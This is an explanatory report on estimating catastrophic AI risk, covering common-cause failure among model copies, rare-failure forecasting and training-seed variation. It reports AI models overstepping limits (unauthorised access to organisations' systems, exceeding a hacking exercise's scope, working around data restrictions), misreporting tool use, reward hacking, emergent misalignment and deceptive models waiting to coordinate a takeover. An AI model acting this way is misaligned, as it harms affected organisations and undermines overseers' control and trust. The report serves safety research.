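Reliability engineers call this kind of dependence common-cause failure. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines it as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. Engineers distinguish the root cause from the coupling factor, which exposes several components to that cause at once. Examples of coupling factors are a common design, maintenance routine or environment. For copies of an AI model, the most obvious coupling factor is the weights. Shared instructions or a shared monitoring system could be another.

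Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, in June 1996, because of a shared fault of this kind. The rocket carried two identical navigation units running the same software, so that one could take over if the other failed. The software tried to convert a number that was too large for the space reserved for it, and both units shut down, the backup a fraction of a second before the main one. A third identical unit would not have helped, because it would have been running the same software.

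The nuclear industry has studied common-cause failures since the 1970s because, as Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, shared causes can undo the benefit of redundancy. The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, in which a common cause makes every component in the group fail at once, according to PTC's software manual page *Beta Factor Model*. If two pumps each fail one time in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail together one time in a million. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a common cause, both fail together about one time in 10,000, or a hundred times as often.

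With the pumps, the shared cause makes disaster more likely, whereas with SketchyBot it made disaster less likely. The difference is that the plant is in trouble only if both pumps fail, while a single failure by SketchyBot is enough to end the world. The same ten copies of a model can be in either position. Suppose each copy has a 5 percent chance of being misaligned:

| | At least one misaligned | All ten misaligned |
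|---|---|---|
| Independent copies | 40% | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| Identical copies | 5% | 5% |

If one misaligned copy could cause a catastrophe by itself, similar copies are safer, because the risk is 5 percent instead of 40. If a takeover needs all ten copies, or if nine are meant to monitor the tenth, copies that differ are much safer. The takeovers by groups of agents that Carlsmith describes are more like the second case, and so is any plan to have copies of a model check each other's work.

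Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows that safeguards protect less when they depend on each other. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had described four ways for humanity to survive: AI hits a technical ceiling, people ban further research, the systems turn out aligned, or people detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has an even chance of working after the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5^4, or 6.25 percent. But Grossi points out that much of the detection would probably rely on aligned AI, so it would fail if alignment failed. If half the possible methods of this kind of oversight rely on aligned AI, the chance that oversight works after alignment has failed drops from 50 to 25 percent, and the risk of destruction rises to 9.4 percent. Counting a research ban as another form of oversight, which would also have failed by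 then, raises the risk to 10.4 percent. Grossi uses the starting figure of 50 percent to represent complete ignorance and admits that the principle behind it is controversial, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on that figure.

When components share a cause of failure, a fault in one is also evidence about the others. When inspectors find a deficiency in one part of a nuclear plant, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, adjusts the estimated probability that the same deficiency has affected every redundant part of that kind. The NRC says this adjustment is often a substantial part of the deficiency's importance. The beta distribution gives a similar result for AI. If SketchyBot runs in a sealed test environment, where a disaster is survivable, and fails in month 61 after 60 quiet months, the estimated hazard for the next month becomes 1.05/62, or about 1.7 percent. That is 21 times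 what it would have been after another quiet month. The estimate rises for every copy, including those that have never misbehaved.

Buying models from several suppliers does not necessarily make their failures independent. The NRC notes that products from different manufacturers can share a design, and models from different AI companies may also be similar.

### What a quiet record can show

The hazard falls over time on the assumption that a dangerous system is about as likely to cause a catastrophe in its first month as in any later month. But a misaligned system may behave well until it can win. SketchyBot's inventor had the same reservation and treated survival as some, but not strong, evidence of safety.

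Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a system is misaligned, and that if it is, it has a 1 percent chance each month of revealing this by some slip. The probability that a misaligned system stays quiet for 60 months is 0.99^60, or 0.547. An aligned system always stays quiet. By Bayes' rule, the probability of misalignment after 60 quiet months is

(0.05 × 0.547) / (0.05 × 0.547 + 0.95) = 2.8 percent

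Five years of good behaviour have not even halved the original estimate. It would take more than 19 years to bring it down to half a percent. The result depends heavily on how often the system slips:

| Monthly chance that a misaligned system reveals itself | Probability of misalignment after 60 quiet months |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 0.01% |

If someone then gives the system an opening that it would certainly take, with a 95 percent chance of success, the risk in month 61 is 2.8 percent × 0.95, or about 2.7 percent. The beta distribution gave 0.08 percent for the same month, less than a thirtieth of that.

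The frailty model explains the difference. If frailty has a gamma distribution, which is the usual choice, with a mean of 1 and a variance of v, the average hazard among survivors is

h₀ / (1 + v·H₀)

where h₀ is the baseline hazard now and H₀ is the baseline hazard accumulated so far. With v = 10 and a baseline of 5 percent a month, H₀ reaches 3 after 60 months, and the average hazard falls to 1/31 of the baseline. But if the system had no opportunity to do harm in those 60 months, H₀ is still zero and there is no reduction at all. When an opportunity does arrive, the survivors face the full 5 percent. What reduces the estimate is exposure to real danger, and a calendar full of safe months may contain very little of it.

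Running more copies can help a developer learn faster whether a model is misaligned. If each of a hundred copies of a misaligned model would have an independent 1 percent chance of slipping each month, one month without a slip lowers the probability of misalignment from 5 to 1.9 percent, and a year without one lowers it to less than one in a million. This works when slips are accidents of each copy's situation, such as a confusing instruction that leads it to reveal too much. It fails if the weights contain a reliable disposition to wait, because all hundred copies will then wait, and the developer learns about as much from watching them as from watching one.

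Different kinds of test can have the same weakness. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) notes that intelligence agencies often want at least two independent ways to identify something such as an attack. Unless analysts fully understand the sources of uncertainty, the two methods may not be entirely independent, and both may be wrong for the same reason. Similarly, ten safety evaluations of an AI model would provide little more evidence than one if the model recognized all of them as tests.

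One objection to learning from survival is that nobody can observe a past extinction of their own species. *Existential risk*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, concludes that we can't estimate the future risk from the past, because survivors will find a record without an extinction however high the risk was. Taken literally, this means that SketchyBot's survivors should still expect a 5 percent risk in month 61, even if they began with the widely spread beta distribution. That seems too strong. In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, fifty marksmen in a firing squad all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. The objection also doesn't affect the 21 percent figure, which is the risk estimated before switching SketchyBot on, and it doesn't rule out learning from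 failures that people survive.

### Updates, new tools and new settings

A record of safe operation only counts for the system that produced it. Suppose SketchyBot's developer replaces the model from time to time, and each replacement has its own unknown p, drawn afresh from Beta(0.05, 0.95). The risk over five years then depends on how often the developer does this:

| New model | Risk over five years |
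|---|---|
| Never | 21% |
| Every year | 54% |
| Every three months | 85% |
| Every month | 95% |

If a new model is used every month, the trials are independent and the original SketchyBot calculation is correct. Real updates are seldom this drastic. A small adjustment to the weights probably leaves most of a model's dispositions unchanged, in which case much of the old record still applies and the risk lies between the first row and the others. But a short update can occasionally do great damage, like the one that ended the Viking 1 mission.

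The risk can also restart when the weights stay the same but the conditions of use change. The faulty navigation software on Ariane 5 came from its predecessor, Ariane 4, where it had caused no trouble. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster after launch, which made a value the software computed too large for it to handle. Ariane 4's safe flights were evidence only about how the software behaved at Ariane 4's speeds.

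Giving an AI model access to a bank account or a company's servers could have a similar effect. A system that has no money can't misuse it, even if it is disposed to, so five years without a theft are weak evidence of what it will do once it has some. One rough correction is to count only the months that resemble the new setting. If six of SketchyBot's 60 quiet months resemble it, the estimated hazard for the next month is 0.05/7, or 0.7 percent, nearly nine times the figure for the full record. If none do, the estimate returns to 5 percent.

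## Rare failures that appear as use grows

Copies of one model share their weights but receive different requests. A few of the billions of requests people send may trigger behaviour that no test did, and the chance that someone sends such a request grows with the total number sent. The evidence for this is stronger than for any other way risk could accumulate with use, because researchers can study it in existing models, using failures much milder than a catastrophe.

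Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, then release it to answer far more, sometimes billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked whether such small tests can predict failures that appear only in deployment.

### How often a single query goes wrong

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same query can produce different answers. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a specified harmful behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a chemical weapon. Measuring this probability distinguishes a query with a one in 1,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour from a query with no chance, whereas a test that samples one answer per query will nearly always pass both.

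Jones and colleagues use it to describe a deployment of n queries in three ways. The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among the n queries. The behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as one half. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour if the model answers each query once:

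1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This again multiplies survival chances, but with a different hazard for each query. Aggregate risk is the relevant measure if one bad answer is enough to cause disaster. Worst-query risk matters more when an attacker can find the most dangerous query and send it repeatedly.

### Extrapolating to queries nobody has tested

A test of 1,000 queries will probably not include a one-in-a-million query, so the paper estimates how bad such queries are from the worst ones in the test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. The highest elicitation probability in a deployment of n queries should usually be near Q(n).

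The method, which the paper calls Gumbel-tail, first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

This stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 1,000 has −1.93, and 99 percent has 4.60. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, shows that under fairly general conditions their distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the one called the Gumbel distribution. Far out in its tail, the fraction of queries scoring above ψ, written S(ψ), falls exponentially, so its logarithm is a straight line:

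ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. By definition, a fraction 1/n of queries score above the score of Q(n), which we can call ψₙ. Substituting 1/n for S gives

−ln n = aψₙ + b

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting the score back into a probability gives

−ln Q(n) = e^(−ψₙ) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Since a is negative, the right-hand side is a constant times a negative power of n. As n grows, −ln Q(n) shrinks towards zero, and Q(n) rises towards 1 without passing it. To forecast, the researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

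The paper's formula has ln n − b where the derivation gives ln n + b. Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst elicitation probability is one in a million at 1,000 queries, and that each hundredfold rise in queries halves −log₁₀ of that probability. The line then has a = −6.64 and b = −24.35. At 1,000 queries, the formula returns one in a million with the correct sign but 99 percent with the printed sign. The paper's reported forecasts are nowhere near that far off, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

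If the same line holds for all the more dangerous queries, the invented case gives these results:

| Queries | Worst-query risk | Expected harmful answers | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.00007 | 0.007% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.7% |
| 10 million | 3% | 0.66 | 48% |
| 1 billion | 18% | 66 | nearly 100% |

Worst-query risk rises a thousandfold in the first step but only about thirtyfold in the next. Someone who assumed another thousandfold rise would have predicted a 100% risk at ten million queries.

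By contrast, the expected number of harmful answers grows in proportion to the number of queries, provided people draw their queries from a fixed distribution. Each new query then carries the same average hazard, here about one in 15 million. The expected number is the count-indexed term N·p from the start of the report, with p as the average elicitation probability. A small test can't measure that average, because in this example about 99 percent of the hazard comes from the most dangerous thousandth of queries, and half of it comes from roughly one query in 180,000. A thousand test queries would probably include none of that last group.

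The risk can also be high without any query that reliably produces a harmful answer. In this example, only about one query in 430 billion would produce a harmful answer more than half the time, yet ten million ordinary queries have nearly an even chance of producing at least one. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that aggregate risk could be high even though no single query was likely to elicit a harmful answer.

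### How accurate the forecasts were

The paper justifies its choice of the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy. A language model's average prediction error falls as a power law with the amount of training, and searching through more queries is a little like doing more training. The analogy is suggestive at best, so the case for the method depends on whether its forecasts are accurate.

For the main experiment, the researchers chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. A version of Claude trained to comply with requests wrote 100,000 queries for each, all meant to draw out harmful information. The researchers then measured how likely four models were to give one particular harmful sentence in reply. The models, all now old, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, the researchers forecast how high the risk from the worst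 query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the results with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, whereas their own method fits a line to the top ten.

A further experiment looked at misaligned choices. Claude wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up as, say, a sales or medical assistant. The researchers gave a model each prompt along with multiple-choice questions in which one option meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. The table gives the average error of each forecast in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

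| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, harmful information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful information | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, and an error of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk for harmful information were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. If the average error of 1.7 covers the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 3,000. Many of these misses probably involve tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk 34 percent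 of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. Underestimates are the errors that could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Errors of this size greatly change the estimated risk when the expected number of failures is near one. In the invented case, ten million queries carried a 48 percent risk of at least one failure. That risk would fall to 3 percent if the average hazard were 20 times lower, an error of 1.3 powers of ten, and a failure would be almost certain if the hazard were 20 times higher.

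The chance that a model writes one exact sentence is only a rough proxy for harm, because the model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key piece of information. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether that information would appear in more than 50 percent of answers to the worst query. The multiple-choice results are also limited, since a model that picks a power-seeking option may not act that way when it has real tools.

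The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating a thousand times further than the researchers checked. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Real users find new uses for a model, and attackers change their approach when one fails, so a forecast could be wrong even if the trend held for queries like those tested.

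### Asking the same question ten thousand times

Even a query that looks safe can produce a harmful answer if people send it often enough. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models without trying to get around their safety training. They first had the models answer each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, and then sampled 10,000 answers with the usual randomness.

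| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe on single answers but differed by ten percentage points after repeated sampling. Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer to more than four fifths of the requests, even in 10,000 attempts. Models therefore differ greatly in how much risk heavy use exposes, and testing one answer per request can miss much of the difference.

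Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed with importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and then divided each answer's count by how many times more likely the change had made it. Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. In 500 samples, the unsafe version will give it about 50 times. Each occurrence counts for only a thousandth, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably not have produced the answer at all. In their experiments, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

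The researchers also had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective. One request to Phi-4, about demeaning people for their gender, had an estimated harm probability of five in a trillion. The most harmful of its 25 rewordings had a probability of 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. Choosing the most harmful rewording exaggerates the effect of a typical change in wording. Still, the comparison shows that a safe result for one phrasing may not hold for another, and millions of users will phrase the same request in far more than 25 ways.

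Angell and colleagues then used the estimates for 30 percent of the rewordings to predict the worst-case risk among the remaining 70 percent, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so the two groups probably contained many versions of the same requests. This made the test easier than predicting what people will ask next year. The experiments also covered only single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before answering, and the method requires access to the model's weights.

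### Failure rates in actual use

Both papers used queries that researchers had chosen or generated. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has since measured how often its models misbehave in real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They took conversations with an older model and had a new model rewrite the last reply without seeing the original. Another model graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, ranging from forbidden sexual content to deceiving users about the use of tools. The researchers used the rates of misbehaviour in these replies as predictions, and compared them with the rates in real use after the new model's release.

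The predictions were usually close, with a median error of 1.5-fold across the models studied in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or about one reply in 2,800. At that rate, a billion similar replies would contain about 350,000 cases. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real conditions, which they expect to reduce.

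Behaviour this common is fairly easy to measure, but a catastrophic failure would have to be much rarer or it would have happened already. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has only a 9.5 percent chance of containing it. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had been free of some failure, its true rate could still be as high as one in 430,000 at 95 percent confidence, or 2,300 failures in every billion conversations.

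In the same data, the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. For the kinds that changed most, the rate changed more between models than within a deployment. Calculator hacking first appeared with a new model, GPT-5.1. Differences in what users asked could explain the variation within a deployment, but OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during that time, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

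For AI agents that can act on the internet, the rate depends even more on the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. The search found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four came from cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts, all from cybersecurity tests in which internet access seemed possible, had found three of the four.

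In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise with its usual cyber safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

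| Setting | Transcripts or runs | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search of internal transcripts | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |
| Cybersecurity tests with possible internet access | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| UK hacking exercise with internet access | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |

The highest rate is about 25 million times the lowest. The rates are not strictly comparable, because they cover different models and kinds of incident. But most of the gap probably reflects differences in opportunity, since a model answering questions without internet access cannot break into anyone's server. Adding another 481 million transcripts of that kind would halve the overall rate without making any model safer. The 43 runs also do not show that a fifth of all hacking exercises would go wrong, because they repeated one kind of test with the same model.

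Milder incidents also occur outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring for its internal agents, from probes of the model's internal activity to human investigators. Incidents like those at Anthropic show that agents sometimes overstep their instructions in ordinary work. To estimate a hazard rate from them, a developer would also have to count the tasks in which an agent had a similar opportunity and did not take it.

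### From unwanted answers to catastrophe

More queries reveal rarer outputs, but they don't give a model new abilities. If a model lacks the knowledge to make a certain weapon, a billion queries will not produce a correct explanation, except by luck. (Combining many attempts on one problem can achieve more than a single attempt, but that is a different mechanism.) Estimating the risk therefore requires multiplying the rate of bad behaviour by the chance that it leads to catastrophe. If one agent task in ten million led to an attempt to escape human control, a billion tasks would produce about 100 attempts. If no agent at that level of capability could succeed, the risk of catastrophe would be zero. If each attempt had a one-in-10,000 chance of success, the risk would be 1 percent, and ten times as many tasks would raise it to 9.5 percent.

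A catastrophe would probably also require a long series of harmful actions, whereas these studies mostly measure a single answer. If a takeover needed ten actions, each with an independent chance of one in 1,000, the chance of all ten would be 10^−30, which is too low for any realistic amount of use to matter. If the first action always led to the other nine, the chance would be one in 1,000. The first figure is probably far too low, because an agent that has taken one harmful action may be much more likely to take the next, but we can't work out from single answers where the real chance lies between the two.

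Longer tasks give each agent more chances to go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. One long task may now contain hundreds of occasions for an unwanted action, so counting tasks would not capture the increase. Capability and use increased the hazard together in this example, because the new model's persistence made each obstacle more dangerous and also gave it time to meet more of them.

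OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. After seeing it in limited internal use, the company paused access, built new tests from the failures, retrained the model and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar repairs after the hacking incidents, with changes to containment, monitoring and the practices of outside testers. The UK institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

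Repairs can stop risk from growing with use. Suppose a flaw in a model causes a minor failure once in 100,000 queries and a catastrophe a thousand times less often, or once in 100 million. If the developer leaves it in place for a billion queries, H is 10 and catastrophe is almost certain. If the developer instead removes the flaw after ten minor failures, the model will have answered only about a million queries with it, and the risk is 1 percent. For any one flaw,

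H = k × ρ

where k is the number of minor failures before the repair and ρ is the number of catastrophes expected per minor failure, here one in a thousand. The number of queries after the repair doesn't appear in the formula. If every flaw gave this kind of warning and the developer always acted at the same k, risk would accumulate with the number of flaws in the model, and heavier use would only bring them to light sooner.

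Repairs take time, however, and k includes the failures that occur before the repair is finished. Suppose a repair takes a week. At a million queries a day, the model answers seven million queries with the flaw still in place, and the risk of catastrophe is about 7 percent. At a billion queries a day, H would be 70 and a catastrophe would be nearly certain, even though the flaw and the repair time are the same. Releasing a model to a few users first, or pausing access during the repair as OpenAI did, keeps k small.

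Some flaws may cause no minor failures. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a particular phrase appears, and none of the test queries contains it. A line drawn through the ten worst elicitation probabilities from the test would then give no sign of the problem. The Gumbel-tail method depends on the worst queries in the test being milder versions of the worst queries in deployment. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures inevitably appear only once a model receives the full range of real requests, and proposes looking for them in how users respond. That could help find mistakes that users notice, but it would do little to detect a model that successfully deceived them.

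Detecting deception often depends on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. If so, the measured rate of misbehaviour could fall while the true rate stayed the same, and k would keep growing without prompting a repair.

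## New training runs and new developers as fresh draws

Fixing a flaw in one model does not fix the next model, which may have different flaws. Copies of a model have the same weights and therefore the same dispositions, but a new training run starts from different random numbers and often uses different data. It could therefore produce a dangerous model even if the last run produced a safe one. If every run is a fresh draw, risk will keep growing as fifty companies train their own models, even if none of those models is more capable than existing ones. But if all runs that use today's methods turn out the same way, the fiftieth company's run adds almost no risk.

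### A shared layer and a layer for each run

A simple model has two layers. In the shared layer, there is a probability s that the methods everyone uses are unsound at this level of capability, in which case every run produces a dangerous model. If the methods are sound, each run still has its own independent probability r of going wrong, perhaps because of unlucky starting weights or a bad batch of data. If one dangerous model is enough for a catastrophe, the risk from n runs is

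P(n) = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − r)^n

For small s and r, the cumulative hazard H is close to s + n·r. This is the sum from the start of the report, with training runs as the trials. The shared layer contributes s once per capability level, and the other layer contributes r once per run.

In each row of this table, the first run carries a 5 percent risk. Only the split between the layers differs.

| Shared risk s | Risk specific to each run r | One run | Ten runs | A hundred runs |
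|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4% | 1.04% | 5% | 13.5% | 66% |
| 2.5% | 2.56% | 5% | 25% | 93% |
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |

In the second row, the shared layer accounts for about four fifths of the first run's risk, yet ten runs together carry nearly three times the risk of one. If people could be sure that the first model was safe, they could rule out the shared cause, and the second run's risk would be 1.04 percent, about a fifth of the first run's. Good behaviour so far gives less assurance than that, because a misaligned model may behave well until it has an opportunity to cause harm.

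Even a small r matters if there are enough runs. If r is 1 percent, 69 runs bring the risk from this layer alone to 50 percent. If r is 0.01 percent, reaching 50 percent would take nearly 7,000 runs, more than anyone is likely to carry out at the frontier.

### Repeating a recipe with a different seed

Nobody repeats a frontier training run just to see whether the result changes, because each run costs too much. But researchers have repeated smaller runs, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance details of training such as the order of the examples.

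Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, repeated both pre-training and safety training. They used 25 recipes for pre-training data, the huge body of text from which a model first learns. For each recipe, they took models from three pre-training runs and gave each model the same safety training twice with different random seeds, which produced 150 small models. They measured how often each model failed to refuse various harmful requests and compared the pattern of failures between models.

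| What two models have in common | Correlation between their failures |
|---|---|
| Same pre-training run, different safety-training seed | 0.984 |
| Same data recipe, different pre-training run | 0.811 |
| Different data recipe and pre-training run | 0.779 |

For this kind of failure, a new pre-training run is a partly fresh draw, while repeating the safety training on the same base model changes very little. Models from different pre-training recipes still had much in common, perhaps partly because they all received the same safety training and partly because some requests are easier for any model to refuse.

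For the average failure rate, by contrast, the data recipe accounted for 49 percent of the variation between models, the pre-training run for 32 percent and the safety-training seed for 19 percent, though all three estimates are rough. About half of the variation therefore came from chance details that a developer would not normally choose.

Research on "emergent misalignment" comes closer to studying bad aims, which are different from a failure to refuse requests. It looks at models that misbehave on unrelated questions after fine-tuning (a shorter round of further training) on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each, and did the same with secure code for comparison. They then had each model complete 240 unfinished sentences and scored the results for alignment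 from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the models trained on insecure code scored than those trained on secure code.

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

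The other seven models showed no significant effect with either seed. Three models seem to have become misaligned with one seed but not the other, which is evidence for fresh draws, though some of these differences may depend on where the significance threshold was set. Llama's drop of 0.99 fell short of significance, while Qwen3-235B's drop of 1.02 was significant. The second seed also gave the larger effect in all five models. If the seeds had unrelated effects in each model, the same seed would give the larger effect in all five only one time in 16. Perhaps the seed had a small effect common to all the models, for example by putting the training examples in the same order for each.

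The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. In 40-step training runs, Qwen3-235B showed no significant misalignment up to step 24 with one seed and up to step 12 with the other. A developer who stopped the second run at step 24, based on the first, would have trained it for twice as long as was safe.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated a different kind of training, rewarding Llama-3.3-70B for passing tests on coding problems. The tests were incorrect, so the model could pass only by cheating. The researchers then measured its misalignment in other situations, such as whether it would frame a colleague for a crime. In the five runs where the model learned to cheat this way, its overall misalignment score was between 0.25 and 0.36. Before four further runs, the researchers trained the model on documents that presented such cheating as acceptable, hoping to stop the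 misalignment from spreading. The scores in these runs were between 0.37 and 0.55.

The worst run in each group therefore scored about one and a half times as high as the mildest, but the groups did not overlap, so changing the recipe mattered more than changing the seed. Changing the recipe also made things worse, contrary to the researchers' intentions. If every developer had adopted the documents as a safeguard, that mistake would have been a shared cause of misalignment in their models. Runs that never learned to cheat showed no increase in misalignment, so chance can still have a large effect if a model discovers the cheat by luck.

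Other repetitions show a similar mixture. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five fine-tunes of each combination of model and data, differing only in seed. Harmfulness rose in every case, and the largest gap between seeds was 0.73 against 0.82. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a team whose models learned to cheat on tests without becoming broadly misaligned. It contrasts this with an attempt by the UK AI Security Institute, where misalignment was inconsistent and varied a lot between seeds. In one pair of the institute's runs, the model framed a colleague in 65 percent of trials with one seed and 39 percent with the other.

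In most of these experiments, the recipe and the base model largely determined whether misalignment appeared, and the seed changed how severe it was. But two to five runs are too few to learn much about rare outcomes. If one run in a hundred produced a far more dangerous model, there would be a 95 percent chance that a group of five runs included no such model. We would need about 300 runs, all without such a model, to show with 95 percent confidence that r is below 1 percent.

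### Does the first advanced system settle the matter?

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued in 2020 that advanced AI systems will probably be alike in alignment. He expected training to cost far more than running a finished system, so developers would deploy many copies and most other organisations would buy access instead of training their own. Competitors, such as governments worried about relying on a foreign company, would copy a method that had already worked because a failed run would be so expensive. Developers would also use the first advanced system to help build the next, which would tend to have similar alignment. More reckless developers would eventually be able to afford their own systems, but Hubinger expected the frontier to be far ahead by then.

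On this view, s is much larger than r, and the first advanced system largely settles whether later ones are safe. The first system's alignment is therefore critical even if progress is gradual and many companies take part. Hubinger also thought that systems this similar could easily coordinate. If they were deceptive, they could wait for the best moment and act together, so people would be unlikely to get a small early failure as a warning.

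Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that he expected systems to share algorithms but not fine-tuning data, since companies were already fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3 for different tasks. He thought alignment depended significantly on the fine-tuning. He still expected most systems to end up similarly aligned, because people would work to make them so. He added that if people can learn from failures and correct later systems, the first system's alignment does not determine theirs. Similarity might prevent an aligned system from exposing a misaligned one, but a deceptive system could still get caught through incompetence, or a researcher could demonstrate the deception.

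Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning mostly determines which task it does and does not change whether it is aligned. He also expected many organisations to copy methods even after someone had shown them to be unsafe.

Later experiments partly support both of them. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three models, fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports respectively, gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time, so very different subject matter had fairly similar effects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could predict a model's alignment scores after fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand. None of the different learning schedules they tried taught the narrow task equally well and left the model better aligned. Both results suggest that much of the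 outcome is already present in the base model, as Hubinger would expect.

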